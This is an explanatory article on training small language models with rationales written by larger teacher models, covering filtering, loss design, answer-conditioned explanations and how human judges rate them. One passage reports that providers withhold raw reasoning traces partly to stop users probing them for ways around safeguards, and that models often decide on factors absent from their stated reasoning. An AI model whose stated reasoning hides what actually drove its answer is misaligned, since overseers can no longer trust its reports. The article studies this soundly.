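# Explanations from stronger language models as training targets for smaller ones, and how people judge their quality

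## How one model's explanations are used to train another

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the text so far, and the software picks one. Developers first train the model on a very large, general body of text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, until the continuations they want become probable.

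Large models tend to do better than small ones but cost much more to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a requirement of at least 350 gigabytes of graphics memory for a single model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One remedy is distillation, which computer scientists were already describing in 2006 as model compression. A developer runs a large model, the teacher, on a set of questions and trains a small model, the student, to reproduce its output. In the simplest version, the student learns only the teacher's answers. The short correct answer to a training question, such as an option letter or a diagnosis, is called its label. Since about 2022, developers have also trained students to write the teacher's explanations. A written explanation that accompanies a label as training text is called a rationale.

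An example from Hsieh and colleagues, a word problem about carpeting a floor, shows why rationales are useful for training. The rationale includes the rule that area is length times width, which a small model might need a great many examples to learn if the labels were only numbers.

Many developers treat the teacher model's explanations as if an expert had written them. They train the student model to produce similar explanations and score its output against the teacher's. Whether this is justified is a separate question from whether the training works, though people often confuse the two.

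### Prompting, filtering and fine-tuning

Suppose a developer wants a student model that answers simple physics questions. One training item asks whether (A) an iron nail, (B) a glass marble or (C) a block of pine floats in fresh water, and its label is C.

The developer first prompts the teacher to write out some reasoning before it answers the question. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used only an instruction to think step by step, followed by a second request for the final answer. Hsieh and colleagues put about ten worked examples before the question, each with a question, a rationale and a label, and let the teacher continue the pattern. Both methods produce a few sentences of reasoning and an answer.

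A program then compares the teacher's answer with the label and discards the item if they differ. This filter takes little effort because nobody has to read the explanations, but that also means it can miss bad reasoning. A teacher that guesses among three options will pick the correct one a third of the time, regardless of its explanation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not ensure correct reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. When they examined the completions with correct answers for one of their tasks, which involves working out dates, they found reasoning errors in 27.6% of them.

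Filtering also reduces the amount of training data. The teacher in that study solved 79% of the problems in one set of arithmetic word problems but only 40% in a harder set, where a filter would discard more than half of its explanations. Some developers avoid this loss by giving the teacher the correct label and asking for an explanation that matches it, called a label-shown rationale. Others do not filter. Hsieh and colleagues describe a procedure that extracts rationales and then trains on them, with no check in between. When they used human labels, a student could therefore learn the human's answer to a question together with an explanation the teacher had written for a different answer.

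The last step is fine-tuning. The developer joins each question to its target text. For each token in the target, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the target's earlier tokens. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The training software then shifts the student's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss for the batch, and moves on to the next batch.

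The student lowers its loss by reproducing the teacher's text, whether or not that text is true. During training, it predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes.

### Three formats and two losses

The same item can go into training in several forms. The question stays as it is and only the target changes.

| Format | What the student learns to write after the question |
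|---|---|
| Label-only | C |
| Rationale-first | An object floats if it is less dense than water. Iron and glass are denser than water, and pine is less dense. The answer is C. |
| Label-first | The answer is C. An object floats if it is less dense than water. Iron and glass are denser than water, and pine is less dense. |

Order matters because each token the student writes depends on the ones before it. A rationale-first student must write its explanation before it can answer, so a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the answer. A label-first student's explanation comes too late to change its answer, and a developer who wants only the answer can stop the output after the first few tokens.

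Write x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the label. The loss for a rationale-first target is then

loss = − log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

where p(r | x) is the probability that the student gives to the whole rationale after seeing the question, and p(y | x, r) is the probability it gives to the label after seeing both. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The rationale in the table runs to some thirty tokens and the label to one, so unless the developer reweights the terms, nearly all of the loss concerns the wording of the explanation and very little of it the answer. For a label-first target the two terms become − log p(y | x) and − log p(r | x, y), and the same imbalance holds.

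Hsieh and colleagues avoided the joint target. Their method, Distilling Step-by-Step, turns each item into two separate tasks. A short prefix in front of the question tells the student which one to do, and the loss adds them up:

loss = − log p(y | label prefix, x) − λ log p(r | rationale prefix, x)

averaged over all the items. The weight λ lets the developer decide how much the explanations count relative to the answers. A student trained this way can also skip the explanation altogether in use, which saves time and money.

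This method has a drawback for anyone who wants the explanations themselves. The student produces its answer and its rationale in separate runs, and no term in the loss links them. It could answer C under the first prefix and argue for the glass marble instead under the second.

### The early results

Ho and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the teacher and smaller GPT-3 models, with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, as students, and tested them on twelve reasoning tasks. Besides filtering by answer, they introduced the idea of sampling several rationales for each question. A language model that picks tokens with some randomness can give a different explanation each time it runs, and for some tasks they drew as many as 64 per question. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the largest student got 15.0% right after training on labels alone, 33.3%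 with one rationale per question and 53.3% with up to 64. The teacher scored 78.9%.

MultiArith is one of the tasks on which the method works better. With a single rationale per question, the largest student beat its label-only counterpart on seven of the twelve tasks and lost on the other five. It scored 56.8% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while the label-only model scored 76.2%.

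The main comparison in Hsieh and colleagues' paper is between teacher and student, and it needs careful interpretation. The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models of three much smaller sizes. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM after training on labels and explanations for 80% of the available data. The same student trained on labels alone did not match PaLM even with all the data.

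The student outperformed PaLM only partly because of the explanations. It had also trained on thousands of items labeled by human annotators, while PaLM had seen only a handful of worked examples in its prompt. When the labels came from PaLM as well, the student needed 11 billion parameters to outperform PaLM on ANLI.

Holding everything else fixed gives a fairer measure of what the explanations added. When the smallest T5 model (220 million parameters) was trained on the full set of human labels, adding PaLM's rationales raised its accuracy on ANLI from 43.6% to 49.6%. Accuracy on the other three tests rose by one to three percentage points. The gain on ANLI disappeared when Hsieh and colleagues combined the rationale and label into a single target.

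### Traces, summaries and explanations written to order

The loss has changed little since then. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the rationale-first loss given above to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write the formula for a physical field from heat maps of it. They call their 1,500 training rationales "gold", although a seven-stage program generated them with access to the correct formula. One stage lists what is visible in the images, a later one works out what the formula should make visible, and others build a derivation from the first to the second. The last stage checks, among other things, that the text does not reveal the formula.

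The text available as a training target has changed much more. The leading models are now reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. OpenAI says its models' reasoning runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas the rationales of 2022 were a few sentences long. Developers who have such traces can still filter them by answer and train on them token by token. In a joint target, however, the label's share of the loss shrinks from one term in thirty to one in many thousands.

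A trace also differs from a textbook explanation. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes a model that tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons those that don't work. A good trace may therefore contain many false statements, each ideally followed by its correction. A student trained on it learns to predict the errors as well as the corrections, and it makes little sense to require every sentence in such a target to be true.

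In 2022, developers could collect a single text from GPT-3 as training data, because what it wrote when told to think step by step was both its working and its explanation. With a reasoning model these can be separate, and the teacher can supply three kinds of text. The raw reasoning trace is the working itself. A summary is a shorter account of the trace, which the teacher may not have written. An explanation written on request is ordinary visible output in which the teacher explains an answer, perhaps for a particular kind of reader, and it may follow the trace closely or hardly at all. Checking these explanations therefore does not check the traces, and a summary can read smoothly even where the trace digresses.

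The three largest Western developers mostly do not expose the raw reasoning traces of their frontier models. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of the models in its API, which now include GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers a summary on request. It also restricts how customers can carry hidden reasoning from one model to another, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

Anthropic also states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers can see only a summary written by a different model, and on Claude 5 and later models they have to request it. Some Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar policy of providing summaries but withholding the full thoughts.

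Besides competition, concern about misuse is another reason for this reticence. In an earlier post about making Claude's thinking visible, Anthropic worried that malicious users might study the thought process to find ways around the model's safeguards. It added that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in their thinking, so even a raw trace is not a full record of how the model reached its answer.

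Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, and whoever runs it can read everything it generates. OpenAI has released one such model, gpt-oss, and a user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, notes that it gives full access to its reasoning.

Developers may lack permission to train on a model's explanations even when they have access to them. The OpenAI services agreement in force in mid-2025 forbids business customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, still list that agreement among those that govern use. An older version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), shows what sort of exception the company had in mind, since it let customers use output to build models meant primarily to categorise, classify or organise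 data. A student that only sorts medical notes by diagnosis would seem to fit that description, while one that explains its diagnoses to patients fits it less clearly.

The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* likewise prohibits using the service to develop competing models, and bars attempts to extract or replicate its components. Both companies' restrictions on training depend on whether the resulting model competes, regardless of whether the student learns from labels or from explanations.

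Frontier companies can train small models on raw reasoning traces that nobody else sees. An outside developer who wants to train on raw traces needs an open-weight teacher or a model of their own. When an outsider reports training a student on a closed frontier model's reasoning, the training text was most likely a summary or an explanation written on request.

### The argument for treating such explanations as gold

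A gold reference is one that a qualified person wrote or checked. People who treat a strong teacher's explanations as gold seldom write out their reasons, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. The teacher's explanations are correct, and they support the answers that go with them.
2. Ratings by human judges can establish that this is so.
3. A student trained on explanations does better than one trained on answers alone.
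4. The explanations that people rate highest, from the strongest teacher available, teach best.
5. The student's own explanations become as dependable as the teacher's, and nothing unwanted comes with them.

If all five hold, a developer loses nothing of importance by using the teacher's explanations where an expert's would otherwise have gone.

Better answers from the student do not show that the teacher's explanations were correct. In Ho and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of the rationales that reached the right answer on the date task contained faulty reasoning, yet training on one rationale per question raised the largest student's score from 14.4% to 60.4%. A developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect the rationales. Ho and colleagues even report signs that the faulty rationales helped.

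Early studies offer some support for the idea that the strongest teacher models produce the best students. Ho and colleagues found that student models performed better when their teachers performed better. Hsieh and colleagues got larger gains from PaLM's rationales than from those of a model with 20 billion parameters, although the difference on one of their four tests was only 0.04 percentage points. Both studies compared teachers by size or accuracy. Neither tested whether the explanations that people rate highest are also the most effective for training, and Hsieh and colleagues left the effect of rationale quality to future work.

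Both studies measured success by the student's answers, not its explanations. Ho and colleagues also read samples of their students' rationales and found some of them repetitive and digressive.

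## What "gold standard" can mean for an explanation

A label can be a gold standard in the same sense as the answer key to a multiple-choice test. One answer is right, and although it may take an expert to establish it, anyone can then check other answers against it without using judgment, so two markers will always agree.

Explanations have no answer key, because a question can have several correct explanations. If asked why a block of pine floats in fresh water, a physics teacher might say that pine is less dense than water, an engineer might say that the block displaces its own weight of water before it is fully under, and a botanist might mention the tiny air-filled cells in the wood. All three are right, but they share almost no words. A developer who used the first as the gold standard and scored the others by their similarity to it would mark two correct explanations as poor.

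People vary like this even on very short texts. In natural language inference, an annotator reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) examined annotators' reasons as well as their labels, and found that in 16 of 122 items people had chosen the same label for different reasons. Two annotators of one item both answered "neutral", but one asked whether the view reported in the text was true, while the other accepted it and asked whether planes alone would be enough. *LiTEx* (2025), a scheme for classifying such explanations, attributes this variety to a "plurality of valid reasoning strategies". *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) also found cases in which annotators chose different labels but gave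 similar explanations.

A reference explanation, which people use as a training target or a scoring standard, can be good but is rarely the only good one. If another explanation differs from it, someone still has to decide what criteria to use, then read that explanation and judge it.

### Gold and silver

A gold reference is written or checked by a qualified person, while a silver one is generated by a machine and only partly checked by people. Both labels describe where a text came from and who checked it, which is some evidence of quality but no guarantee. Researchers also use the terms loosely. For example, the "gold" rationales in *Hidden in Plain Sight* came from a program and would be silver under this definition.

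Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, were more careful and called their model-written solutions silver, because no domain expert had verified them. They add that other valid solutions may exist. The solutions were meant to help a model judge what sort of knowledge each of 7,340 Korean multiple-choice questions calls for. GPT-5.4 was given each question with its options and correct answer, and wrote a solution that also explained why the other options were wrong.

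They then checked whether the solutions contained enough information to reach the answer. They deleted every explicit statement of the final answer (218 in total) from a sample of 150 solutions and gave GPT-5.4 the remaining text with the question and the options. It answered all 150 questions correctly, compared with 118 (78.7%) when given only the question and the options.

The solutions point to the right option, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the individual steps are true. GPT-5.4 was both writer and reader, so it could write a plausible but false premise and then accept it when reading. The solutions also dismiss the wrong options, so a reader can pick the remaining one without following any argument for it. GPT-5.4 also wrote solutions to 32 questions that it had missed unaided. Seeing the answer may have reminded it of the right rule, or it may have found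 a rule to fit the answer, and the score would be 150 out of 150 in both cases.

A very high recovery score can be a warning sign. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, calculate how much of a model's uncertainty about the answer disappears when it reads the rationale. Valid reasoning should remove some of that uncertainty, but they argue that a disproportionately high score suggests the rationale already contains the answer instead of working towards it.

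How good a silver reference needs to be depends on its use. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade questions on the level of knowledge they require and on how hard that knowledge is to apply, then compared its grades with those of two people on 60 questions. When the model was also given the silver solutions, its chance-corrected agreement with the people on difficulty of application rose from 0.47 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect, exceeding the 0.60 the two people reached with each other. Agreement on knowledge level fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so the solutions seem to have helped with one judgment and hindered the other. Kim and colleagues use them as supplementary material, not as true solutions.

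### Six qualities

Someone who calls an explanation good may mean any of six things. Factual correctness means its statements are true. Support for the label means those statements, if true, give a reason to choose this label over the alternatives. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Usefulness is what a particular reader can understand or do after reading it. Value as training text is how much a student model improves by learning to write it, which nobody can know for certain without training one.

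An explanation can easily be a gold standard in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a teacher might write different explanations for C, the correct answer to the earlier question about the iron nail, the glass marble and the block of pine.

| Explanation | Correct? | Supports C? | Plausible? | Useful to a child? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine is less dense than water, and iron and glass are denser. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the child knows what density is |
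| The block of pine is the one that floats. | Yes | No, it only repeats the answer | Barely | No |
| Light things float, and the block of pine is the lightest of the three. | No | Yes | To many people | No, it misleads |
| Pine comes from a conifer, and iron rusts in water. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The net upward force on a submerged body is (ρ_water − ρ_body)gV, which is positive only for the pine. | Yes | Yes | To a physicist | No |

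The third explanation should worry a developer most. It reaches the right label, so a filter that compares answers would keep it, and it would very likely pass a recovery check like the one in *KLEAR*. A student model that learned its rule would then give wrong answers about a heavy log and a small coin.

The table has no column for faithfulness because readers cannot judge it from the text alone. Suppose two teachers answer C, one because it compared densities and the other because it had memorized the quiz, and both write the first explanation word for word. That explanation is faithful only for the teacher that compared densities. A model that wrote "C has been the answer to most of these questions" might be perfectly faithful while giving no reason to think that pine floats. An expert's explanation describes the physics, not the workings of any model. A student could reproduce it exactly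 and still have arrived at its own answer in some other way.

Training value is also missing, because it can't be judged from the text alone either. Ho and colleagues' student model improved on date problems even though many of its rationales contained faulty reasoning.

Some of the other distinctions are measurable. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, set out to separate rationales that add something from vacuous ones, like the second in the table. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous version merely states that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. Chen and colleagues train one model to predict the label y from such a vacuous sentence b, and another to predict it from b together with the rationale r. The score is the difference:

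REV = log p₁(y | r, b) − log p₀(y | b)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the two models give to the label. A positive score means that the rationale adds information in favor of the label. A score of zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score that it points elsewhere. Two older measures, which compare a model's accuracy with and without the rationale, gave high scores to vacuous sentences. REV is no test of truth, however. As Chen and colleagues point out, it can give a positive score to a rationale for the wrong answer, provided the rationale argues for it with something new.

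### Explanations written with the answer in view

The *KLEAR* solutions are label-shown rationales, because GPT-5.4 had the correct answer when it wrote them. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) also uses label-shown rationales. Its prompt gives the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a passage, a question, a candidate answer and the correct yes-or-no label. The teacher must justify the label in two to five sentences without using "yes", "no", "true", "false" or their synonyms.

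A teacher model that already has the answer is writing a justification for it, and can include only the facts that fit. The explanation may still be true, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning leads to the answer if the model would have justified a different answer just as readily.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tested this by replacing the correct answer in a model's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one, then letting the model reason to a conclusion. On 44 science questions, it reached the planted answer 59.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% expected from its ordinary errors. On 40 biology questions, the figures were 62.5% and 14.0%. The samples are small, and the model tested was a copy of a student with fewer than four billion parameters, so a frontier teacher may well reach the planted answer less often. Still, a developer can run the same test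 on any teacher before using rationales it wrote with the label shown.

Forbidding the teacher to mention the answer can make its reasoning depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues measured this dependence by how much more certain a model became about each next token when it could see the answer. When they told the model to conceal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the measured dependence increased. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Students trained on these texts also performed worse. The experiments used long reasoning, and the effect may be smaller for short explanations.

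The clearest evidence that rationales written with the answer shown can do harm comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of reasoning traces for the same 935 mathematics problems. For one set, they gave it only the problem. For the other, they also gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They kept only the traces that reached the correct answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

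On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1%, about the same as the untrained model, while the copy trained on label-shown traces scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Label-shown traces tend to be shorter, so Lee and colleagues also cut the ordinary traces to matching lengths, and the student still scored 95.0%. When models from two other families wrote the traces, training on the label-shown versions lowered the student's score by 10.2 and 14.8 points.

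Part of the problem is visible in the traces. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the label-shown traces, compared with 26.6% of the ordinary ones. The student learned to state an answer early, which is of little help when it has not yet worked one out.

The instruction mattered much more than whether the prompt included the answer. When the answer was still in the prompt, but the instruction was to derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Under two more neutral instructions it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. This also seems right to me from ordinary experience, since a textbook author knows every answer in the book and can still write a proper derivation.

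Lee and colleagues also tried the more common practice of showing the teacher the answer only for problems it had failed. Traces written with the answer shown then made up 45.8% of the training set, and the student's score fell by 4.0 points.

The students showed no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. But these students had trained on mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of training on multiple-choice rationales written by a model that was shown the correct answers.

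Comparing final answers cannot detect any of this. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "observational equivalence", because reasoning that produced the answer and reasoning composed afterwards to fit it can lead to the same answer. They propose having a model turn each rationale into a short program, then testing whether the program solves similar problems with different numbers. For a Llama model on mathematics, filtering by answer kept 86% of rationales, and adding this test reduced the share to 52%. Some of the rejected rationales may have failed only because the model mistranslated them into programs. A method that works on new problems is sound, but the model may not have used it to reach its original answer, so the test is more direct evidence of correctness than of faithfulness.

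### When nobody knows the right explanation

*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a question that, unlike a mathematics problem, has no derivation an expert could check. The researchers trained a student model to predict which pension scheme, if any, flexible workers in China would choose to join. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted each worker's choice from income, household circumstances, contribution history and local pension rules, and explained its prediction. In 11,839 cases, or 88.9%, the prediction matched the survey and the researchers kept the explanation. For the other 1,483, they showed the teacher the true outcome and had it write a new explanation.

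The survey records what each worker did, so the label can be gold, but it does not record why. An explanation that cites a worker's low income or long contribution history is a guess about the worker's motives, and there is no recorded answer to check it against. The regenerated explanations are the most doubtful, because the teacher had first predicted a different outcome from the profile and then had to explain the real one using the same facts, which may not have included the worker's actual reason.

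The regenerated explanations made no clear difference to the student's predictions. The student scored 0.9316 out of 1, and a version trained without these explanations scored 0.9352, a gap within the margin of error. The researchers also asked 27 people, most with backgrounds in economics, insurance or public administration, which model's explanation they trusted most. The participants chose the student's in 157 of 324 cases and the teacher's in 117. However, they already knew what the worker had done, which may have favored whichever model had predicted correctly. They had no access to the worker's reasons either.

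### Necessary and sufficient steps

An explanation can also include unnecessary material or leave out things that matter. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, using explanations of whether a claim on social media is real or fake. They collected 316,000 fact-checked claims and had large models verify them, often in more than ten steps. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a filter that checks only the verdict keeps many lucky guesses.

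They measured what each step contributes by deleting it and seeing how the confidence of a model changes:

contribution of step i = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x, r without step i)

Here x is the claim, r the full rationale and y the verdict. A step that contributes nothing, or less than nothing, is unnecessary. A rationale counts as sufficient within a given number of steps if its most helpful steps alone make the model as confident as the whole text does. (The formula in the paper in fact requires very slightly more confidence, which makes it a strict test.)

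Even in rationales that reached the correct verdict, an average of 42.85% of the steps lowered the model's confidence in that verdict, and most steps had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues observe that people often need just a few key pieces of evidence to recognize a false claim, but only about 2.8% of these rationales were sufficient with two steps and about 12.9% within four. Explanations from gpt-oss-120b, a more capable reasoning model, were no tidier, and in nearly half of them practically every step contributed negatively.

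The steps in that 42.85% may still be true and useful. A fair explanation may mention evidence for the other side, which should lower confidence in the verdict. If two steps make the same point, deleting either one changes little, so both look useless. The measure also depends on the model whose confidence it tracks, and a person might need a step that the model doesn't. Still, the figures show that a correct verdict can leave much uncertain about the quality of the explanation behind it.

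### The flaws of human-written references

Some human explanations have the same faults, so these faults don't count against teacher explanations in particular. Many human explanations in research datasets come from crowdworkers, who may have no special knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues used two collections of human rationales for commonsense questions, CoS-E and ECQA, and noted that the ECQA rationales are better. A developer who treated both as gold because people wrote them would be accepting two different levels of quality.

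*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied automatic tests to human rationales in six datasets. These rationales are passages that people marked as evidence for a label, and are simpler than written explanations. A passage is sufficient if a model is about as confident in its prediction when given only that passage as when given the full text. It is comprehensive if removing it lowers the model's confidence.

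The human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

Some low sufficiency scores came from poor human rationales, and others from a flaw in the test. In one item, the question is whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The marked evidence includes the release date but omits the album's title, and its sufficiency score is 0.005. In another, the text describes a man sitting on a couch, and the claim is that he is lying down. The annotator sensibly marked the two verbs, but the model had not learned that they conflict, and the score was 0.002.

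Human references may still be the better choice overall. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on ECQA, human rationales ranked above machine-written ones on REV and both older measures, although the models behind the REV scores had trained on human rationales, which may have raised the scores of similar text. But a developer who scores a model's output by its resemblance to a human reference also rewards it for repeating the reference's mistakes. For example, a model that marked the title of *No Way Out* along with the date would give better evidence but lose points for including the title.

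## How human judges rate explanations

Explanations have no answer key, so developers usually assess a teacher model's explanations by asking people to read and score some of them. The second premise of the argument for treating such explanations as gold is that these scores can show whether the explanations are good. Whether they do depends a lot on what the judges have to look for and what else they can see while they read.

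### MentaLLaMA, from prompt to ratings

In *MentalLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained small models to read a social media post, judge whether the writer shows signs of a condition such as depression or stress, and explain the judgment. The models, called MentaLLaMA, were versions of Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they learned from explanations written by ChatGPT. These models are now very old, but developers still check their data in much the same way. For example, three mental health professionals rated machine-written conversations on five-point scales for *PSY-STEP* (2026), a project on counselling dialogues.

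MentaLLaMA started from ten existing datasets of labeled posts with hardly any explanations. Domain experts wrote 35 explanations for each dataset, 350 in total. The prompt for each post included the post's label and a few of these explanations as examples, and ChatGPT wrote an explanation to match. This produced 105,000 explanations, about 72,000 of which went into the training set.

The researchers relied mainly on automatic checks because there were too many explanations, 105,000, to read by hand. The first check compared the label in ChatGPT's response with the one in its prompt, since the two sometimes differed. For example, a post about when to take a pregnancy test was labeled PTSD, and ChatGPT reasonably responded that the writer showed no sign of a mental disorder. The labels matched more than 90% of the time in seven of the ten datasets, but less than 70% of the time in T-SID, a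 set of Twitter posts labeled automatically. Experts checked and corrected the mismatched cases, which must have numbered more than 1,400 in T-SID alone.

The second check tested whether a classifier could recover the label from the explanation. The classifier scored above 93.5% on ChatGPT explanations it had not seen, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Like the recovery check in *KLEAR*, this does not test whether the explanations are true.

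The third check compared ChatGPT's explanations of 350 posts with the experts' own using BART-Score, in which a language model estimates how well one text matches another. Several of the same researchers had already tested BART-Score against human ratings in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023). Its correlation with the judges' overall score was 0.43 when ChatGPT had classified the post correctly and −0.04 when it had not. BART-Score is therefore least useful for explanations of misclassified posts, which most need checking.

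Finally, three PhD students in quantitative psychology scored 200 randomly chosen explanations from 0 to 3 on four criteria. The scoring guide for three of the criteria is roughly as follows.

| Score | Consistency | Reliability | Professionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contradicts the label | Unreliable, with invented facts such as symptoms that are not in the post | No evidence, or a highly critical symptom is missing |
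| 1 | Supports the label, but is hard to read and has several errors | Partly reliable, with wrong reasoning from real facts | A little evidence, but more critical symptoms are missing |
| 2 | Supports the label and is mostly readable, with a few minor errors | Mostly reliable, with misinformation or wrong reasoning that is not critical | Several pieces of evidence, with only less critical symptoms missing |
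| 3 | Supports the label, fluent and free of errors | Completely reliable | All the relevant evidence in the post |

Most explanations averaged above 2.5 for consistency and above 2 for reliability, and Yang and colleagues concluded that they were good overall. But a reliability score of 2 is not very reassuring for a training target, since an explanation can contain some misinformation and still get that score under the guide. Averaging also hides disagreement between judges. If two judges give an explanation 3 and the third gives it 1 because the reasoning is wrong, the average is still 2.33.

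The fourth criterion, overall quality, adds no independent evidence, because the guide derives it from the other three. An explanation gets 0 overall if its consistency or reliability is 1 or below, and 3 only if all three scores are 3. The rules for overall scores of 1 and 2 have gaps and overlaps. An explanation with 3 for consistency, 3 for reliability and 1 for professionality qualifies for both. Six of the 64 possible combinations, such as 3, 2 and 2, have no overall score. Those six contain only 2s and 3s, which seem to make up most of the ratings, so the judges must often have used their own discretion.

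Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 explanations from the 13-billion-parameter student. These averaged above 2.2 on every criterion. They were about as good as ChatGPT's on consistency and reliability but much worse on professionality. The researchers attribute the gap in professionality to the student's weaker knowledge of psychology.

The comparison may make the student look better than it is. ChatGPT was given a label in its prompt, whereas the student had to choose its own. Judges following the guide rate whether the evidence supports the label, not whether the label is right. The student's F1 score was only 45.5% on a dataset about the causes of depression and suicidal thoughts, where a coherent argument for the wrong cause could still earn a 3 for consistency.

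### One name, several criteria

"Reliability" has two meanings in this field. In the MentaLLaMA guide, it means how much a judge trusts the evidence in an explanation. Statisticians use it to mean how consistent a measurement is, for example whether different judges give the same score. Calling the first "rated reliability" and the second "agreement" helps avoid confusion.

The meaning of reliability as a rating criterion can change between studies. Judges in the earlier study scored fluency, reliability, completeness and overall quality, also from 0 to 3. They assessed reliability using a list of depressive symptoms headed by suicidal thoughts. In the MentaLLaMA guide, a similar list is part of professionality, and reliability covers invented facts and faulty reasoning. The reliability scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable, although largely the same group designed both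 in the same year. The MentaLLaMA guide also makes fluency part of consistency, so an explanation that supports its label but reads badly gets a 1 for consistency.

The symptom list also suits only some of the data. It covers signs of depression, but the ten datasets also deal with loneliness and everyday causes of stress such as school. A good explanation of why exams stress someone may mention none of the listed symptoms.

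*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) points out that two NLP studies that both report "fluency" do not necessarily measure the same thing, and argues for standard names and definitions. The same concern applies to rationales. *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines "coherence" as the absence of redundant information, which few readers would guess from the name.

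Separate criteria are still better than a single score. Three researchers in that study read 100 rationales from a small student model and judged most of the eight criteria with a yes or no. Eighty rationales passed on fluency, naturalness and readability together, but only 40 passed on logic, consistency and coherence. So at least 40 read well but failed on substance or repeated themselves, which a single quality score could easily have hidden.

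### Scales, judges and what the judges see

Studies also differ in how judges record their opinions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 recent computational linguistics conference papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. About a quarter of the papers used yes-or-no judgments. Pairwise comparisons, scales with verbal labels and numeric scales each appeared in slightly more than a fifth.

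Pairwise comparisons are easy for judges, who don't have to decide what a score of 2 means, and they work well for choosing between two teacher models. They can't show whether either teacher is good enough, because judges pick the better explanation even when both are wrong. A rating scale can, if judges interpret the scores the same way. The protocol in *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) helps them do this by describing what a report must do to earn each score, so that they don't just go by their overall impression.

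Practice can also help judges. For *OPOR-Bench* (2025), a study of reports on public opinion, three experts independently rated 50 reports, and the researchers measured how well the experts agreed before having them rate a separate set of 500. Such training makes scores more uniform, but it may also teach judges to overlook the same things as the trainer.

Mei and colleagues found that half of the papers that describe their judges' backgrounds call them domain experts, but the term is used loosely. The experts who rated MentaLLaMA's training data were doctoral students in a branch of psychology concerned with measurement and statistics, which does not in itself qualify anyone to diagnose patients. *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of therapy notes, used licensed therapists for every task, including comparing sentences with a transcript, which non-experts could do according to its protocol. Crowdworkers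 cost less and can tell whether a text is readable or matches a source in front of them, but they are more likely to miss errors that take training to recognize. For example, many would probably accept the wrong explanation that a block of pine floats because it is the lightest of three objects.

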